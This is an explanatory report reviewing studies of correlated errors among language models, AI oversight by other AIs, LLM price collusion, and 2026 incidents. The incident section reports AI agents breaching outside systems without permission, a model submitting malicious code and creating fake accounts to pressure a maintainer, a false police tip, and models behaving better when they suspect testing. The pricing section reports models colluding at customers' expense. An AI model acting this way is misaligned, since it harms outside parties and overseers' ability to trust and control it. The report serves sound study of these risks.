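Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor guide to whether one would catch the other's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

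Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so when two models both answered wrong, random picks would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had nine wrong answers, and random picks would match 13% of the time overall. The average pair matched 42% of the time.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts that when two average models from different companies are both wrong, they will give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers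 knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that could remain:

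CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Independent models score 0. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The scores rose with accuracy. The researchers could not establish why, but question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

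These shared mistakes weaken a model's ability to check others. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the rest, that model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated weaker models. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade two others. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was better.

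Some of the matching comes from the questions, because models with nothing else in common can choose the same tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. It also measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their written responses together, since a compression program saves more space on texts with similar patterns. The score for shared failure, where 0 means chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Developers could use such a test to pick models that fail together less often, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

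### Three leading models worth less than two

Most of the models on those leaderboards are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and these three were right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. By the same calculation, the correlation is only 0.28 in the invented example at the start of this report, in which five systems share 30% of their failures.

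Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three models, the result is 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.8.

Copies of a single model are even less independent of one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of one model traded on their forecasts. The paper estimates that the ten copies were worth about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone.

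| Group | Systems | Error correlation | Equivalent independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, forecasting | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, judging | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models, judging | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Open-weight judges (five models, two prompts each) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models, judging | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last row is the most favorable to mixing models. Frontier and open-weight models made rather different mistakes, so combining them doubled the independent evidence. But the mixed group's majority answer was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker models also added mistakes. On a second, harder test, the mixed group did best.

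It isn't clear what makes the models so alike. The forecasting paper's title gives preference optimization as the cause, meaning the training of models toward answers that people or other models prefer. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with one reinforcement-learning method of this general kind, the correlation fell slightly. The frontier models they tested were about as correlated across companies as Google's Gemini models were with one another, so choosing models from different companies did not guarantee that they would make different mistakes.

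Some published correlations probably exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But forecasters can make the same error without sharing a flaw. If two of them independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by 70 percentage points. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

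All these tests measure mistakes of knowledge or judgment, whereas the older argument was mostly about AIs with bad goals. Whether two models miss the same chemistry question does not show whether they share a hidden goal. Still, companies use similar methods to shape their models' behaviour, which is some reason to expect shared failures in goals too. Dung and Mai call training on human feedback a default ingredient in many language models. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses were shared. Their analysis was theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the correlation that Waser and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

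### Where several models help

Partial independence can still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites an experiment in which three versions of a program voted on each output. Voting cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining different models helped less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

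Code is also an exception to the rule that better models fail more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores how often two models' programs fail on the same inputs, where 0 means no more often than chance predicts. The most correlated pair of weak models scored 2.40. The least correlated pair of models scored 0.80, so no pair in that comparison was independent. Stronger models avoided the simple errors that the other models made, so their remaining errors were more distinctive.

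*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out a further limit of voting. If the written specification is wrong, every model that follows it will build the wrong program, and the vote will be unanimous. The same would happen with several AIs that faithfully followed one mistaken account of what people want.

The strongest recent case for many AIs concerns scientific discovery. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that major breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from a single superintelligence. A diverse team searches more widely, because one member may be able to continue where another gets stuck, and it is slower to settle on a wrong answer. It can also divide the work between cautious members who keep the results reliable and bold ones who try unlikely ideas.

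Their example of settling too early is research on stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers blamed excess acid. A few still suspected bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. This resembles Waser's story of the Friendly AIs that outvote a mistaken colleague, except that here the minority was right and took about thirty years to prevail.

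A team that is good at discovery isn't necessarily safe. Adding independent agents raises the chance that at least one finds a cure, but also the chance that at least one does something disastrous. Researchers can test a bad idea and discard it, so a team benefits from its best member and loses little from its worst. But an agent that acts on a bad idea may do harm that the others can't undo. A team that searches more widely is also more likely to find dangerous things, such as new poisons. And the benefits depend on the members thinking differently, while the measurements above give reason to doubt that leading language models do.

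### Sellers that don't compete

Economists have had AI systems set prices to test whether they will cooperate at other people's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 ran rival firms for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The copies were instructed to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate or that their rival was an AI.

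Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged 1.93. GPT-4 settled above the competitive price under both versions of the researchers' instructions. Profits came close to a monopoly's when the instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability". Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The result also held for GPT-5.2 in a later test.

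Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the notes each model wrote to itself between rounds. They rewound finished runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the model chose again, it set a higher price, so fear of retaliation was at least part of the cause. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, it said it would not.

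Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the wording that had produced near-monopoly profits, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the other wording, the average price was below the competitive level. The amount of collusion therefore depends on the model as well as the instructions.

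In both experiments the sellers ran the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether different companies' models would compete harder. Four firms used various combinations of the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column of the table shows how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) toward the monopoly level (100%).

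| Who ran the four firms | Average price | Above competitive price | Extra profit captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 44% | 79% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 13% | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | 97% | below 0% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 56% | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 6% | 2% |

GPT's prices drifted so high that customers left, and its firms earned less than they would have by competing. Firms earned more with a mixture of Gemini and Claude than with either model alone. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and once prices had come down to a comfortable level, both mostly stopped responding to a rival's small cuts.

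The market with one of each of the four models came closest to competition. This fits Drexler's view that differences between systems make collusion harder. But mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The p-value for the four-model market rose from 0.017 to 0.117 when Lee corrected for the number of mixtures tested, so that result could be luck.

Each firm had a good reason to undercut the others. If three firms charged the monopoly price and the fourth cut its price to 1.50, the fourth would raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34, while the others' profits would fall to 0.08. Claude and Gemini usually passed up this gain. They did so without any private channel, since every firm could see the others' prices and respond to them. Limiting communication, another of Drexler's precautions, is harder when the AIs can all see one another's ordinary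 work.

AI sellers can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of each product to supply divided the market between them. There is also some evidence of coordination in real markets. The rise in margins among the German petrol stations did not appear where only one of two local competitors had adopted pricing software.

Garra found that a warning in the models' instructions was the least effective remedy, lowering prices without ending the collusion. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. These results are encouraging for people who want institutions to keep AIs in check, because the institution in the experiment didn't have to understand the models or change their goals. But it had to know the competitive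 price, and a regulator checking a superintelligence's work might have no such benchmark.

The AIs in these experiments served their owners, who wanted profits and got them at customers' expense. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Critch's "production web" of competing companies than for Yudkowsky's AIs that cheat the people they work for. They used simple markets in which the models interacted repeatedly. Still, the results refute the idea that separate AIs with competing interests will automatically compete.

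### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had entered outside systems without permission. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9 Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

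Models from four developers misbehaved in the same way within a few months, which looks like a correlated failure. The incidents may have had common causes, since all the companies train models to finish difficult tasks and test how well they can hack. But each company runs so many tests that the incidents could also have been rare, unrelated failures. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give all the models the same test and count how often they fail together, as researchers have done with exam questions.

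Faulty test arrangements explain part of what happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for attacking the systems it finds. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

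The British AI Security Institute tested this explanation after a separate incident in July, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when researchers asked it separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So for this model, a mistaken belief about the test can't be the whole explanation, though the institute had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they thought they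 were in a test.

The hope that AIs will keep one another in check depends on failures coming to light quickly, and some of these did not. The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam.

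The incidents give some support to the multiplication claim, since each of the four developers added at least one. None was a catastrophe, however, and the companies and the institute could study what had gone wrong. Millidge hoped for this kind of learning from survivable mistakes, but the incidents are weaker evidence about a future model whose first serious break-in can't be undone.

### How much attention the question gets

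Research on groups of AIs is still young. The February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues sorted the dangers into three kinds: AIs that fail to coordinate although they want the same thing, AIs that fight, and AIs that collude. It also listed seven conditions that make these more likely, such as pressure to outcompete others and difficulty making credible promises. Ten months later, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that research into risks that spread through society from interacting AIs was only beginning. They studied imagined scenarios, including one in which AI traders quietly collude in an electricity market.

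Some of the relevant work comes from fairness researchers, who had worried for years about many employers using the same software to screen applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, because good judges should agree about who is unqualified. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way. Shared errors could also cause a group of AIs watching for danger to miss the same threat.

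Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields. It classified 95.4% as disengaged from the other field and only 59 papers as seriously trying to connect the two. Most papers on any subject ignore the neighbouring field, so the percentage alone doesn't prove neglect. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether several AIs would fail together has good reason to read the studies of hiring.

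For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated 24 AI risks and did not place risks from interacting AIs among the five most severe. But they gave every risk, including those from interacting AIs, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even with practical precautions. These figures are expert opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the researchers warn that different definitions could have changed them.

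The top five risks included competition among developers who rush out unsafe systems and the concentration of power in a few hands. The experts gave the competitive race a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. Having fewer developers might reduce that danger but could concentrate power further.
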